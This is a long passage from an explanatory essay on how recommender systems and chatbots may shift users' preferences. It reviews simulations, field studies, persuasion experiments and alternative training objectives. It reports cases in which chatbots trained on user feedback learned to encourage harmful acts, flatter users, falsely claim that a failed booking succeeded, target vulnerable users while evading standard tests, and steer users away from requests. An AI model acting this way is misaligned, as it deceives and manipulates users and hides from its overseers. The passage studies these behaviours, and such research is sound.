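In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues built a more detailed simulation and used it to test a remedy. They represent a user's taste and each item as directions on a circle. The user's engagement with an item is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so it is 1 when they match perfectly, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

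Users tend to choose items close to their own taste, but some do so more reliably than others. Carroll and colleagues made this reliability depend on where a user's taste lies on the circle. In their logit model, β, which sets how reliably a user chooses, is 1 for users at 80° and 4 for users at 270°. If offered an even mix of items, a user at 80° would average about 0.45 engagement per choice, and a user at 270° about 0.86. A recommender can therefore increase engagement by moving users' tastes to 270°, where they make fewer poor choices.

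All the users' preferences start near 130°. These preferences change according to an adapted version of Bernheim and colleagues' theory of chosen preferences, with 90% of the weight on users' existing tastes. Users also expect future recommendations to resemble the most common items in the current batch. A recommender can therefore change what users want by changing what they expect to be offered, so these are adaptive preferences in the ordinary sense.

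Carroll and colleagues compared a myopic recommender with one that used reinforcement learning to plan ahead. They trained both again with a penalty for shifting preferences. The penalty adds two scores to the reward. One rates the user's choices by their initial preferences, and the other by the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations, which stand in for natural shift. The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated runs.

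| Engagement judged by | Myopic | Planning ahead | Myopic with penalty | Planning ahead with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| All three combined | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The system that planned ahead without the penalty produced the most engagement, 7.49 against 5.71. A company that looked only at engagement would have chosen that system. But judged by the preferences users started with, their choices were worth −0.08, so their earlier selves would have been roughly indifferent to them on average. The planning system had moved users away from their original tastes and into one part of the circle. The myopic system pushed them the same way, but less strongly.

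With the penalty, the planning system's engagement fell by about 30%, to 5.28, and its combined score rose from 6.33 to 16.05. The penalised systems were trained to maximise the combined score, so the rise isn't independent evidence that users were better off. It does show that training can keep people's preferences close to where they started or where they would have drifted, though a company that did this might lose engagement. The penalised system's users also made choices that suited their initial preferences (6.21) better than their preferences at the time (5.28), so to some extent the system was serving preferences they no longer held. Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a recommender that tries to keep preferences fixed, so they included random recommendations as a second standard.

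The systems in the table learned by interacting directly with the simulated users. Doing this with real customers would be hard to justify, because a system might manipulate them while it was learning not to. Carroll and colleagues therefore tested a safer method. They generated 10,000 histories of ten choices each and used 7,500 of them to train a neural network to predict how users' preferences will develop. The histories given to the network recorded what each user was offered and chose, but not their preferences. Carroll and colleagues then trained recommenders on the network's predictions and tested them on the original simulated users. The penalised planner scored 15.52 on the combined measure, and the unpenalised one scored 3.36.

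The network ranked these two recommenders correctly, but it predicted a score of 7.17 for the unpenalised one, more than twice its true score. A company that used such a model to compare the two would have picked the better one. If the company had instead approved any system with a predicted score above 5, it would have released a recommender that did far more damage than predicted.

Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a system that plans ahead would act on its incentive to change preferences, and they warn that real settings may differ. If β had been the same everywhere on the circle, users at 270° would have been no more predictable than anyone else, and there would have been much less reason to move users there.

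### Evidence from real users

*Preference Amplification* also reports a three-week experiment on a video recommender at Facebook. The researchers selected users for whom videos with borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allow, made up more than 25% of what they saw over a week. For 37,000 of these users, the recommender multiplied the score of every such video by 0.1, so that it appeared less often. Another 37,000 got the usual recommendations. The two groups saw about the same amount of this content at the start, but the treated group saw less and less of it over time. The treated group's likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

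The rise in interactions suggests that the recommender had been showing these users so much borderline content that it reduced their engagement. The researchers recorded exposure and behaviour, not preferences, so it is hard to tell whether users came to want such videos less after seeing fewer of them. The recommender also had fewer clicks on such videos to learn from, so it might have offered fewer even if the users' tastes had not changed. The researchers could have learned more by ending the treatment and offering both groups the same mix of videos for a few weeks.

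Rystrøm's *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) used Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 to examine whether customers had found it increasingly hard to change their preferences. The study used a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, which Rakova and Chowdhury introduced in 2019. A customer's preference score for a category such as thrillers is the sum of their ratings in a given period, with each rating weighted by how well the book fits the category. The barrier is the sum of the middling preference scores that come between an unusually high score and an unusually low one.

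Suppose a customer's scores for thrillers run 9, 6, 5, 4, 1, and scores above 8 or below 2 count as unusual. The barrier is the sum of the scores in between, 6 + 5 + 4, or 15. A customer who lost interest faster, with scores of 9, 6, 1, would have a barrier of 6. A high barrier is meant to indicate that the customer had to give the system more evidence before it could register the change.

From a dataset of about 51 million ratings, Rystrøm analysed roughly 50,000 people who had given more than 20 ratings and whose preferences had changed by this definition. After adjusting for how many ratings they gave, Rystrøm found that the barrier had grown by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over two decades. Rystrøm doesn't regard this as a "smoking gun". Amazon's recommendations probably depend more on what people browse and buy than on how they rate it, and people who rate that many books aren't typical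 customers.

The measure also leaves out anyone whose preferences didn't change, so people whom a recommender locked into thrillers would be missing from the data instead of raising the barrier. Because the measure adds up ratings, the barrier would rise if customers began giving higher ratings. The study measured only behaviour, and it had no comparison group of customers who bought books without recommendations, so the trend could have causes other than the recommender, such as a larger choice of books.

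An earlier study gives some reason to doubt that recommendations narrow people's tastes. In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues examined MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films. Rystrøm reports that they found a small decline over time in the variety of films users came across, but the decline was smaller for users who followed the recommendations than for those who didn't. If the recommendations were causing the decline, one would expect the opposite. The comparison isn't conclusive, though, because people who follow film recommendations may have had broader tastes to begin with.

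Research on political news has also produced conflicting results. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2015 study of Facebook by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, which found that users' own choices did more to create echo chambers than the algorithm did. They also cite a 2016 study by Flaxman, Goel and Rao, which linked online services both to greater polarisation and to more exposure to the side people liked less, and several studies of online news that found evidence against echo chambers. Evidence that people were seeing a narrower range of news wouldn't show that their political preferences had changed.

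Recent work still uses the word "preference" for patterns of behaviour. *MEMOIR* (2026) presents a recommender designed to keep up with changing tastes, and reports a great deal of "preference drift" among Amazon customers who reviewed electronics and clothing. It compares the mix of product categories in each customer's reviews from one period to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the mix stayed the same. The average was 0.795, and the typical customer reviewed only new items in every period. But someone who bought headphones in March and a winter coat in November may have the same preferences as before and simply not need more headphones.

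Laboratory experiments can measure preferences more directly, since the researcher controls what people see and can ask what they think of it. Carroll and colleagues cite *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, a 2013 study of anchoring by Adomavicius and three co-authors, as evidence that a recommender's display can affect preferences. Anchoring is people's tendency to shift their numerical judgements towards a number they have just seen.

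A rating can shift in this way without the viewer's preference changing. Suppose a viewer would normally give a programme 3 stars, but gives it 4 after the service predicts 4.5. The prediction may have made them enjoy it more, or they may have enjoyed it no more than they otherwise would have and used the prediction as a guide to what 4 stars means. A researcher could check by hiding the prediction a week later and asking the viewer to choose between another episode of that programme and a different programme they had rated 3.5. If the viewer chose the different programme, the prediction would have changed the rating but not the preference, or not for long.

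### Learned tastes and changed tastes

A recommender that is learning a user's tastes and one that is changing them can produce very similar records. Suppose a music service suggests 100 tracks a month to a user who plays 60% of the jazz it suggests and 30% of the pop. In the first month, it suggests equal amounts of each. Because the user plays more of the jazz, it suggests mostly jazz in the second month.

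| | Jazz suggested | Jazz played | Pop suggested | Pop played | Jazz as a share of plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 50 | 30 | 50 | 15 | 67% |
| Second month | 90 | 54 | 10 | 3 | 95% |

When a music service gets better at serving a user's existing taste for jazz, the user may play more jazz even though their tastes haven't changed. Someone who saw only the listening history might mistake this for a growing love of jazz.

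The service could avoid this mistake by measuring how often the user plays each kind of music when it is suggested, which stays at 60% and 30%. But that rate can also change while tastes stay the same. If the service learns that the user prefers piano trios to big bands and picks jazz accordingly, the user might start playing 80% of the jazz it suggests. The rate might also rise because the user has discovered a pianist they would always have loved. Few people would object to that change in what the user knows.

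An average over many users can also shift because some of them leave, an effect Krueger and colleagues built into their simulation. Suppose a news site has 50 readers who click on 80% of its angriest stories and 50 who click on 20% of them, for an average of 50%. If 40 of the calmer readers get fed up and leave, the average among those who remain rises to 70%, even though no reader has become angrier. To rule this out, researchers have to follow the same people over time and find out what happened to those who left.

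Detailed records of individuals don't solve the problem either, because researchers have to infer preferences from choices, and different preferences can lead to the same choices. Carroll and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty by giving their network a rule for how preferences lead to choices, so that it had to learn only how preferences change. They argue that the task would otherwise seem too difficult. The network still did well with a somewhat inaccurate rule, but its predictions got worse as the rule became less accurate. Because the users were simulated, the researchers could check the network's estimates against the true preferences. A company with real users can only test whether its model predicts choices correctly, and a model might do that while being wrong about the preferences behind them.

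Rystrøm suggests testing recommenders with "sock puppets", which are fake accounts that researchers control. Such tests can show whether a recommender offers more extreme videos to a user who watches one, but not whether a person would come to like them, because a fake account has no tastes to change.

A convincing experiment would randomly assign people to one of two recommenders for several months. Before and after, researchers would ask everyone to choose from the same options outside the service, where neither recommender controls what is on offer. They would have to include people who stopped using the service, and repeat the test some time after everyone had returned to the same recommender to see whether any difference lasted. Researchers would still need to determine whether people had learned something about the options or had come to want different things from them. One way would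 be to give both groups the same information and see whether their choices still differed.

The Facebook experiment had the comparison group but not the separate test of preferences, and the Amazon study had neither. Together with the simulations, they support the fairly modest conclusion that deployed recommenders affect what people see, and that adjusting one can change how much people interact with it. YouTube and Meta have both used reinforcement learning in their recommenders, so deployed systems may well be rewarded for changing users. But neither the Facebook nor the Amazon study shows that a recommender changed what its users wanted, let alone that it learned to do so because this raised its reward. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no one had yet measured the extent of recommenders' undesirable influence on preferences in practice.

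Studies of ratings and clicks would probably miss a slow change in tastes even if it were large, so the lack of proof isn't strong evidence that recommenders are harmless. The companies that run recommenders can best look for such a change because they can experiment on millions of people and have records that outsiders don't. Rystrøm points out that they might not report unwelcome results accurately, and wants some way for others to verify what they report.

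## Evidence that chatbots shift values

A recommender can change people only by choosing what to show them, but a chatbot can also argue with, console and flatter them. It runs on a language model, a program that first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing. Companies then adjust the model to produce more of the answers that people approve of. They have often paid people to judge the answers, but users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are free and closer to what a company wants to maximise.

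### Approval without a changed desire

Suppose a woman wants to write a novel good enough to publish. She shows each chapter to a chatbot whose developers train it on her ratings. The chatbot might earn a thumbs-up by praising a weak chapter. Researchers call this sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy. The chatbot could also rewrite so much of the book that she can't work without it. It could teach her to admire the ornate prose it produces easily, which would change her standards for a good chapter. Or she might enjoy her evenings discussing the book with it so much that she no longer wants to publish it.

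Her ratings might be the same in all four cases, but her reaction to a frank rejection letter from a publisher would help distinguish them. If the chatbot had only flattered her, she would be upset and might regret her ratings. If she had become dependent on it, she would want to improve the book but wouldn't know how to start alone. If her standards had changed, she would think the publisher had poor taste. If she had stopped wanting to publish, she wouldn't mind. Only in the last case has she clearly lost a desire, though new standards also affect which book she wants to write.

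### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* shows most clearly how training on approval can produce such behaviour. Williams and colleagues had a small, safety-trained chatbot talk to other language models, which played users and rated each conversation as positive or negative. The researchers adjusted the chatbot towards the replies these users liked and away from those they disliked, then repeated the cycle with the new version.

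Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged users who said they were tempted by drugs or violence, and it agreed with users' political opinions, however extreme. These users already wanted encouragement or agreement, so the chatbot was flattering them and did not need to change their desires.

Other simulated users were undecided about trying something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of these users went ahead. The researchers had programmed those who did to enjoy the experience and then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. This is the paper's closest result to a reward for changing what people want, since the chatbot gains when an undecided person becomes a satisfied one. But the researchers built in that enjoyment, and they call the set-up unrealistic. The users also decided without knowing the risks,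 so part of the change was in their beliefs rather than their desires.

In another test, the chatbot tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentioned it, so the chatbot learned to claim the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then had a second model screen the training conversations and discard the harmful ones. The chatbot stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of the trip, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

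This is close to the fable of the fox and the grapes, except that someone else suggests the grapes are sour. The chatbot can't supply the trip, so it gains if the user stops asking for it. Screening removed the lie but not the incentive behind it, and a remark about the weather is harder to object to than a false confirmation. Even here, a user put off by rain may still want to see New York as much as ever.

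A company could easily miss such behaviour. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from details about their character and treated everyone else properly. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before training. In a version without this 2% limit, the researchers added safety examples, which made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. This improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

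The chatbot's written reasoning might not have revealed the harmful behavior either. When Williams and colleagues had the chatbot reason before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. They warn that such reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at its answers.

Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Wen and others that gives some supporting evidence from real people. Training on human feedback made a model better at convincing evaluators that its wrong answers were right. However, the experiment tested false beliefs, and desires may take longer to change. Williams and colleagues mostly trained their chatbot on conversations of one or two exchanges. They also tried up to ten, but the training became unstable and the harm didn't increase much.

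### Approval in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. The conversations took place during one week in December 2025. An AI model rated each relevant conversation for three risks:

- **Reality distortion:** the chatbot confirms a false or unfounded belief, for example that the user's relatives are spying on them.
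- **Value judgment distortion:** the user leaves moral judgments to the chatbot, for example by asking whether a partner is a bad person and accepting the answer.
- **Action distortion:** the user leaves personal decisions to the chatbot, for example by sending a partner a message that it wrote.

Anthropic gives the rates of severe cases in its own summary of the study:

| Risk | Severe cases | Most common pattern |
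|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 1,300 | Agreeing emphatically with what the user suspects |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 2,100 | Passing judgment on someone's character |
| Action distortion | 1 in 6,000 | Writing a complete script for the user |

Problems were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% of which carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind.

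These figures measure the potential for distortion, not whether anyone changed. A user who always asks the chatbot who is right gets a severe rating for value judgments, even if they would have reached the same verdicts alone. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%, but none for value judgments. The lack of signs for value judgments isn't very reassuring, because the method depended on users recognising the harm and mentioning it in the same conversation, and someone whose values had changed completely would have nothing to regret.

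The researchers examined more than 560,000 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. For each of the three risks, the share was higher in conversations where the risk was judged moderate or severe. It was also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when there were signs that their actions or value judgments had actually been distorted, probably because those signs often included regret.

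Training on these ratings could therefore reward a chatbot for confirming a false belief, even after the user had acted on it. Unless users came back to complain, the training would not discourage bad advice about what to do.

The ratings don't show that users' desires had changed. According to Anthropic, most of these users asked for a verdict or a script and the chatbot provided it, so they may have just liked getting what they asked for. Anthropic concludes that making its models less sycophantic is necessary but won't be enough, since users also contribute to the problem by handing over their judgment.

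Companies often train chatbots using a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. With an AI model's help, they wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit disempowering answers, in which a chatbot takes over the user's judgment. They generated 32 answers to each conversation and had the preference model choose the best from increasingly large samples of them, which imitates increasingly strong training. The proportion of disempowering answers hardly changed, so the preference model did little to encourage or reduce them.

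It is debatable how much harm these answers would do. In one conversation, a tired user who hasn't eaten asks the chatbot to decide what they should do next. One answer orders them to eat immediately and then work for 45 minutes. The other also recommends eating first, but ends by asking what seems doable. The preference model scored the first at 0.84 and the second at −0.14. The researchers counted the first as disempowering, but a hungry person might reasonably prefer it. The researchers admit that their grader sometimes rated answers with identical advice differently because only one included a phrase such as "you know best".

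### Conversations without a recommendation

An experiment can measure people's values before and after a conversation. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice about three real dilemmas. In one, a man had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where he and his partner liked living. After each dilemma, participants filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

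Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of the 200 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had instructed the chatbots to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any value. The other 50 read a fixed, AI-written summary of the considerations.

The main score compared personal values, such as independence and achievement, with social ones, such as tradition and care for others. After the conversations, it moved towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than in the reading group, on a questionnaire with answers from 1 to 6. This difference of 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations is about as large as researchers usually get when they try to change people's values. The shift came mainly from a greater emphasis on achievement and power, while participants' raw ratings of concern for others hardly fell.

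By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with a chatbot, the gap between the chatbot groups and the reading group had disappeared. About two-thirds of it closed because the chatbot groups' scores fell back, and the rest because the reading group's score rose.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that the conversations temporarily made some values more prominent while people were forming a judgment. The conversations took a few minutes longer than reading the summary, so the extra time to think may explain part of the effect. Even a brief shift could matter to someone who signs a contract for the new job before the effect wears off.

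### Deliberate persuasion

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, studied chatbots that were trying to persuade. They recruited 53 young adults in Hong Kong, who rated the immorality of situations such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. If someone's rating was above the middle of the nine-point scale, the chatbot argued for a lower one, and if it was below the middle, the chatbot argued for a higher one. In other conversations, a second chatbot avoided moral questions. These are the average ratings of people who returned about two weeks later:

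| Chatbot's aim | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A more lenient rating (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| A stricter rating (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| No persuasion (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The paper's abstract describes the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the later ratings didn't differ significantly from those just after the conversation, so the results support only the claim that the effect lasted.

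The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer a question twice. The ratings without persuasion averaged close to the middle, so drift from above and below could have cancelled out in that average. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation for the shift in ratings.

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* describes two experiments with nearly 16,000 exchanges in total. One chatbot followed principles of moral duty and the other aimed for the best consequences. Participants moved towards the principles of the chatbot they talked to, and most of the effect remained after two weeks. Talking to the chatbot also influenced their opinions on social and political policies.

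The two studies asked different kinds of questions, so their results may not mean that persuasion lasts while open discussion wears off. Teng and colleagues asked about the same situations that people had discussed, and someone who remembers a good argument about promoting relatives will probably give a similar answer two weeks later. Rahman and colleagues asked about general values after a new dilemma, where a lasting effect would be harder to produce. People can also change their verdict on one manager without changing what they want. Teng's participants showed only limited and inconsistent changes in how severely they thought wrongdoers should be punished.

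Some changes of mind may have been improvements. Landes, Francis and Everett, in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, distinguish being convinced by a chatbot's reasons from deferring to it, and argue that the first can help people grow morally. In their first study, chatbots persuaded people as effectively as human advisers did, even though participants rated the humans as more trustworthy. Teng's participants may also have heard good reasons, but the chatbot chose which side to argue based on their ratings, and would have argued the opposite to someone who started at the other end of the scale.

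### Companion chatbots

A companion chatbot can influence someone over months instead of ten minutes. The worry is that people will come to want less from each other because a chatbot is always patient and available. In the Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues found users who treated the chatbot as a spouse, with anniversaries and a shared history. Anthropic estimates that severe attachment occurs in about 1 in 1,200 conversations.

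Attachment to a chatbot doesn't show that someone wants less from people. One phrase typical of attached users was "I can't find anyone in real life", which sounds like someone who still wants a human partner and has settled for a chatbot. Others compared the chatbot favourably with human relationships. Their desires may have changed, or they may have been accurately describing bad experiences with people.

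Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials from 2025, by Kirk and others and by Luettgau and others, which found no clear long-term benefit to well-being from sustained use of AI. But well-being is a poor measure of whether users' desires have changed, because how lonely someone feels and how much they want friends can change independently. Sharma and colleagues also cite an experiment by Cheng and others in which sycophantic chatbots made people less willing to repair a personal conflict. This is more relevant because it concerns what people wanted to do about a real relationship, but being less willing to repair one conflict is different from wanting less friendship.

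Suppose a user of a companion chatbot at first rates an evening with friends at 8 and an evening with the chatbot at 6. Six months later, they see their friends half as often. If they still rate friends at 8 and eagerly accept invitations, they have only been using the chatbot to fill empty evenings. If they now rate friends at 5 and make excuses, they may want friendship less. Researchers would need to compare them with similar people who had no companion chatbot, since loneliness alone can lower people's hopes.

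### Learning from preferences the chatbot has changed

If a chatbot shifts a user's values and is then trained on that user's ratings, its developers may mistake its influence for what the user wanted all along. The user could adopt the chatbot's aims, and later versions would then learn those aims from the user's ratings.

Personalised chatbots make this more likely. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* favours systems that keep learning from each user's ratings, corrections and behaviour. The paper identifies telling stable preferences from passing noise as the main difficulty. A profile recorded straight after one of Rahman's conversations would have exaggerated the user's ambition, so Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring values beforehand or checking them again later. But a check two weeks later would have accepted the ratings that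 Teng's chatbot had changed, because preferences that come from a chatbot can also be stable.

The experiments with morally programmed chatbots show that users can adopt a chatbot's principles, but researchers chose those principles. Rahman's three chatbots moved people in the same direction without being told to. Rahman and colleagues suspect that this is connected to the Western, individualistic values that earlier research found in such models, but their experiment didn't test this or give any sign that the chatbots were pursuing an aim.

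### From reward to lasting change

For a chatbot to learn to reshape desires, its influence has to earn it a reward. For the new desires to matter much, they also have to last. The main studies each observed only part of this sequence:

| Evidence | Did influence earn approval? | Did training use that approval? | Did anyone measure a change in people? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on simulated users | Yes | Yes | Only in simulated behaviour | Not tested |
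| Rated Claude conversations | Risky conversations did | Not tested | No | Not tested |
| Discussion without recommendations | No sign of it | No | Yes, in general values | No |
| Deliberate persuasion | No sign of it | No | Yes, in moral verdicts | For two weeks |

The two experiments that measured real people's values give little reason to think that chatbots won immediate approval by influencing people. Teng's participants liked the persuasive chatbot about as much as the neutral one and found the two equally convincing. In Rahman's study, people's opinions of the chatbot didn't predict how much their values had shifted. Training a system only on ratings given right after such conversations would have done little to reward it for shifting anyone's values.

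Training on ratings would reward a chatbot more for changing people's values if the change led them to give higher ratings later, as it did with the simulated smokers. Testing whether this happens with real people would require tracking the same users' values and ratings for weeks or months. Williams and colleagues didn't train their chatbot on real people because of the cost and possible ethical problems, but a company that already trains on its users' ratings could run this test without creating a new manipulative system.

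## Training objectives meant to remove the incentive

If such a test showed that a chatbot earned better ratings by changing its users, its developers would need to train it on a different objective. Real-time reward adds up each score as the person gives it. Carroll and colleagues compare it with seven other ways to turn a changing person's judgements into a single number. In the formulas below, *eₜ* is what happens at step *t*, and *R(eₜ; θ)* is the score that a person in cognitive state θ would give it.

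### Letting one self keep score

Under final reward, the person as they are at the end scores every step:

*U = Σ R(eₜ; θ_H)*

People often judge things better in hindsight. A pupil who hated practising scales, for example, may be glad of it years later. But final reward ignores objections that the person has since dropped. Under real-time reward, Bob's horror at his first conspiracy theory protects him from a system that counts reward over only one or two days. Final reward removes that protection, because after a single exposure he is a conspiracy theorist and scores that exposure at 100, whereas he would have scored a day of being left alone at 10.

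Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots resembles final reward, because human raters judge an answer after reading all of it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. The comparison depends on simplifying assumptions.

Initial reward gives the scoring to the person as they were at the start:

*U = Σ R(eₜ; θ₀)*

If a system is scored by what the user wanted before the interaction, changing the user's desires can't change how it is scored, so the system seems to have nothing to gain from changing them. Developers could approximate this by learning what a user wants today, then training the system on that fixed record over long simulated conversations.

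One drawback is lock-in, which means holding a person to earlier preferences they might have revised. Suppose Charlie uses a therapy chatbot and at first approves of some unhealthy habits of thought. A chatbot trained on his initial preferences would encourage those habits, even if he would soon have come to question them. Now suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants. If he later loses his beliefs, the system will expose him to conspiracy theories again, because each exposure is still worth 100 under his original preferences. Asking him again about his preferences every few months may not help, because if he sees conspiracy theories every day, he will ask for more.

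A system may even work to prevent a change in what people want. In the cooking game, people come to like whichever job they do. A player who cares only about delivering plates might walk past the onions and could easily drop one in a pot. That would raise the team's score, and the player might start to like handling onions. A robot that maximises initial reward would block the way, because it gets more reward if the player sticks to plates.

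### The unhappy poet

Serving someone's initial preferences can also change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about a man named Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, though his AI assistant could motivate him. If he did become a poet, he would dislike the life and score each step of it at −10.

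To work through the example, suppose a step is a year and a year of encouragement makes Derek a poet for the following year. Without encouragement he goes back to dreaming. The Derek who dreams of poetry scores each year as a poet at 20, and a year of not being a poet scores 0 whoever judges it. Over ten years, the assistant's plans then compare as follows:

| Assistant's plan | Initial reward | Final reward | Real-time reward |
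|---|---|---|---|
| Encourage him every year | 180 | −90 | −90 |
| Encourage him for nine years, then stop | 180 | 180 | −90 |
| Leave him alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Derek's nine years as a poet are worth 180 by his initial preferences, but he scores them at −90 while he is living them. The assistant gains nothing from the change in his preferences, but it can't give him the life he wanted without causing that change. Final reward, which judges those years by his preferences at the end, doesn't help him either. The assistant can encourage him for nine years and then stop, so that he begins to dream again and looks back fondly on years he hated.

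One could defend the assistant, since Derek wanted to be a poet even if it made him less happy. That may justify encouraging him to try, but it is much harder to justify keeping him at it for another eight years after he has stopped wanting to.

### Finding a better judge

Natural-shifts reward is meant to avoid lock-in. It scores each step by the preferences the person would probably have had by then if the system had followed the inaction policy, π₀:

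*U = Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π₀) R(eₜ; θ)*

If Charlie would have outgrown his unhealthy habits of thought after a year on his own, the chatbot gets no reward for encouraging them beyond that point. The penalty in Carroll's simulated recommender combined this idea with initial reward. But Derek would keep dreaming of poetry if left alone, so the assistant still pushes him into it.

The reader who trusts a news site does no better. If shown only ordinary news, this reader would stay trusting and keep scoring clickbait above news. The system therefore shows clickbait every day under either initial or natural-shifts reward, and receives a total reward of 50 over ten days. But the reader enjoys only the first piece, then becomes distrustful and scores the other nine at 0.

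Natural-shifts reward also gives a system no credit for helping people to develop better preferences than they would have reached alone.

With privileged reward, developers pick one cognitive state, θ⁺, as the right judge:

*U = Σ R(eₜ; θ⁺)*

The judge might be the user with their cognitive biases removed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, made the more ambitious proposal of asking what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. This objective is sound if the developers choose the judge well, but to do that they must already know which of a person's preferences should count, and they can't interview an idealised user. A system can also move someone out of the privileged state by satisfying the preferences they have in it, as when the developers privilege the Derek who dreams of poetry and the assistant turns him into the Derek who hates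 it.

### Forbidding influence

Constrained real-time reward goes back to letting people score each step as they live it, but allows only policies that leave their development as it would have been:

*maximise Σ R(eₜ; θₜ), subject to P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) = P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π₀)*

This constraint rules out influence by definition, including most of what a tutor or a therapist does. Read strictly, it forbids a chatbot from correcting a false belief that the user would otherwise have kept, because "cognitive state" includes beliefs. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy it allows is doing nothing.

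Myopic reward tries to make a system unaware of the future it could exploit. At each step, the system maximises only the current score:

*U = R(eₜ; θₜ)*

A myopic system leaves the original Bob alone, but if Bob already believes conspiracy theories, it shows him more every day, which prevents the recovery that one day without them would bring. It also shows clickbait to the trusting reader, and it is worse at any task that requires planning. The usual training of chatbots is also myopic if a step is a whole reply instead of a single word.

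### Requiring every self to agree

Carroll and colleagues also propose an objective called ParetoUD, which allows influence as long as no version of the person objects. Let *EU(π; θ)* be the expected total for policy π if the person in state θ scores every step. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

*EU(π; θ) ≥ EU(π₀; θ) for every θ in Θ*

Every version of the person that a policy could produce must consider that policy at least as good as the system doing nothing. Doing nothing always meets this condition, so ParetoUD adds a second one. Among the policies that meet the first condition, the system must choose one that can't be made better for one version of the person without being made worse for another.

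In one case where this works, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI system could talk Taylor into either career, and Taylor would then prefer it. Taylor's undecided, cook and teacher selves disagree about which career is best, but they all think staying undecided is worst. ParetoUD therefore allows the system to push Taylor into either career, without specifying which. It doesn't compare scores between selves, because each self compares policies only on its own scale.

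Such agreement is rare. Suppose a policy exposes Bob to conspiracy theories on *k* days out of ten. The original Bob scores it at 10(10 − *k*) − 100*k*, or 100 − 110*k*, and scores doing nothing at 100, so he rejects any policy with even one exposure. That seems right, but the same numbers apply to Diana on her couch, so ParetoUD also rules out even one nudge from her AI trainer, although she would be glad of the nudges after she got moving.

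The set Θ includes every state the system could produce, whether or not it ever does. If Alice's assistant were persuasive enough to make her despise vegetables, an Alice who despises vegetables could veto reminders to eat them, even though she would exist only if the assistant created her. A more persuasive system has more of these selves to satisfy, so ParetoUD may allow it to do less. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if a system has no unambiguously good action, developers should ask whether to build it at all.

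The table shows the policy that scores highest under each objective for people who start in their original state. Where several policies tie, it shows the one that seems worst, as Carroll and colleagues do.

| Objective | Bob, who hates conspiracy theories | Derek, who dreams of poetry | Reader who trusts the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final reward | Expose him | Encourage him until the last step | Show news |
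| Initial reward | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Show clickbait |
| Natural-shifts reward | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Show clickbait |
| Privileged reward, original self | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Show clickbait |
| Privileged reward, changed self | Expose him | Leave him alone | Show news |
| Constrained real-time reward | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Show news |
| Myopic reward | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Show clickbait |
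| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Show news |

Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid harm in all three cases, and they do so by recommending inaction each time. In the clickbait example, showing ordinary news counts as inaction.

### Clicks predicted from original opinions

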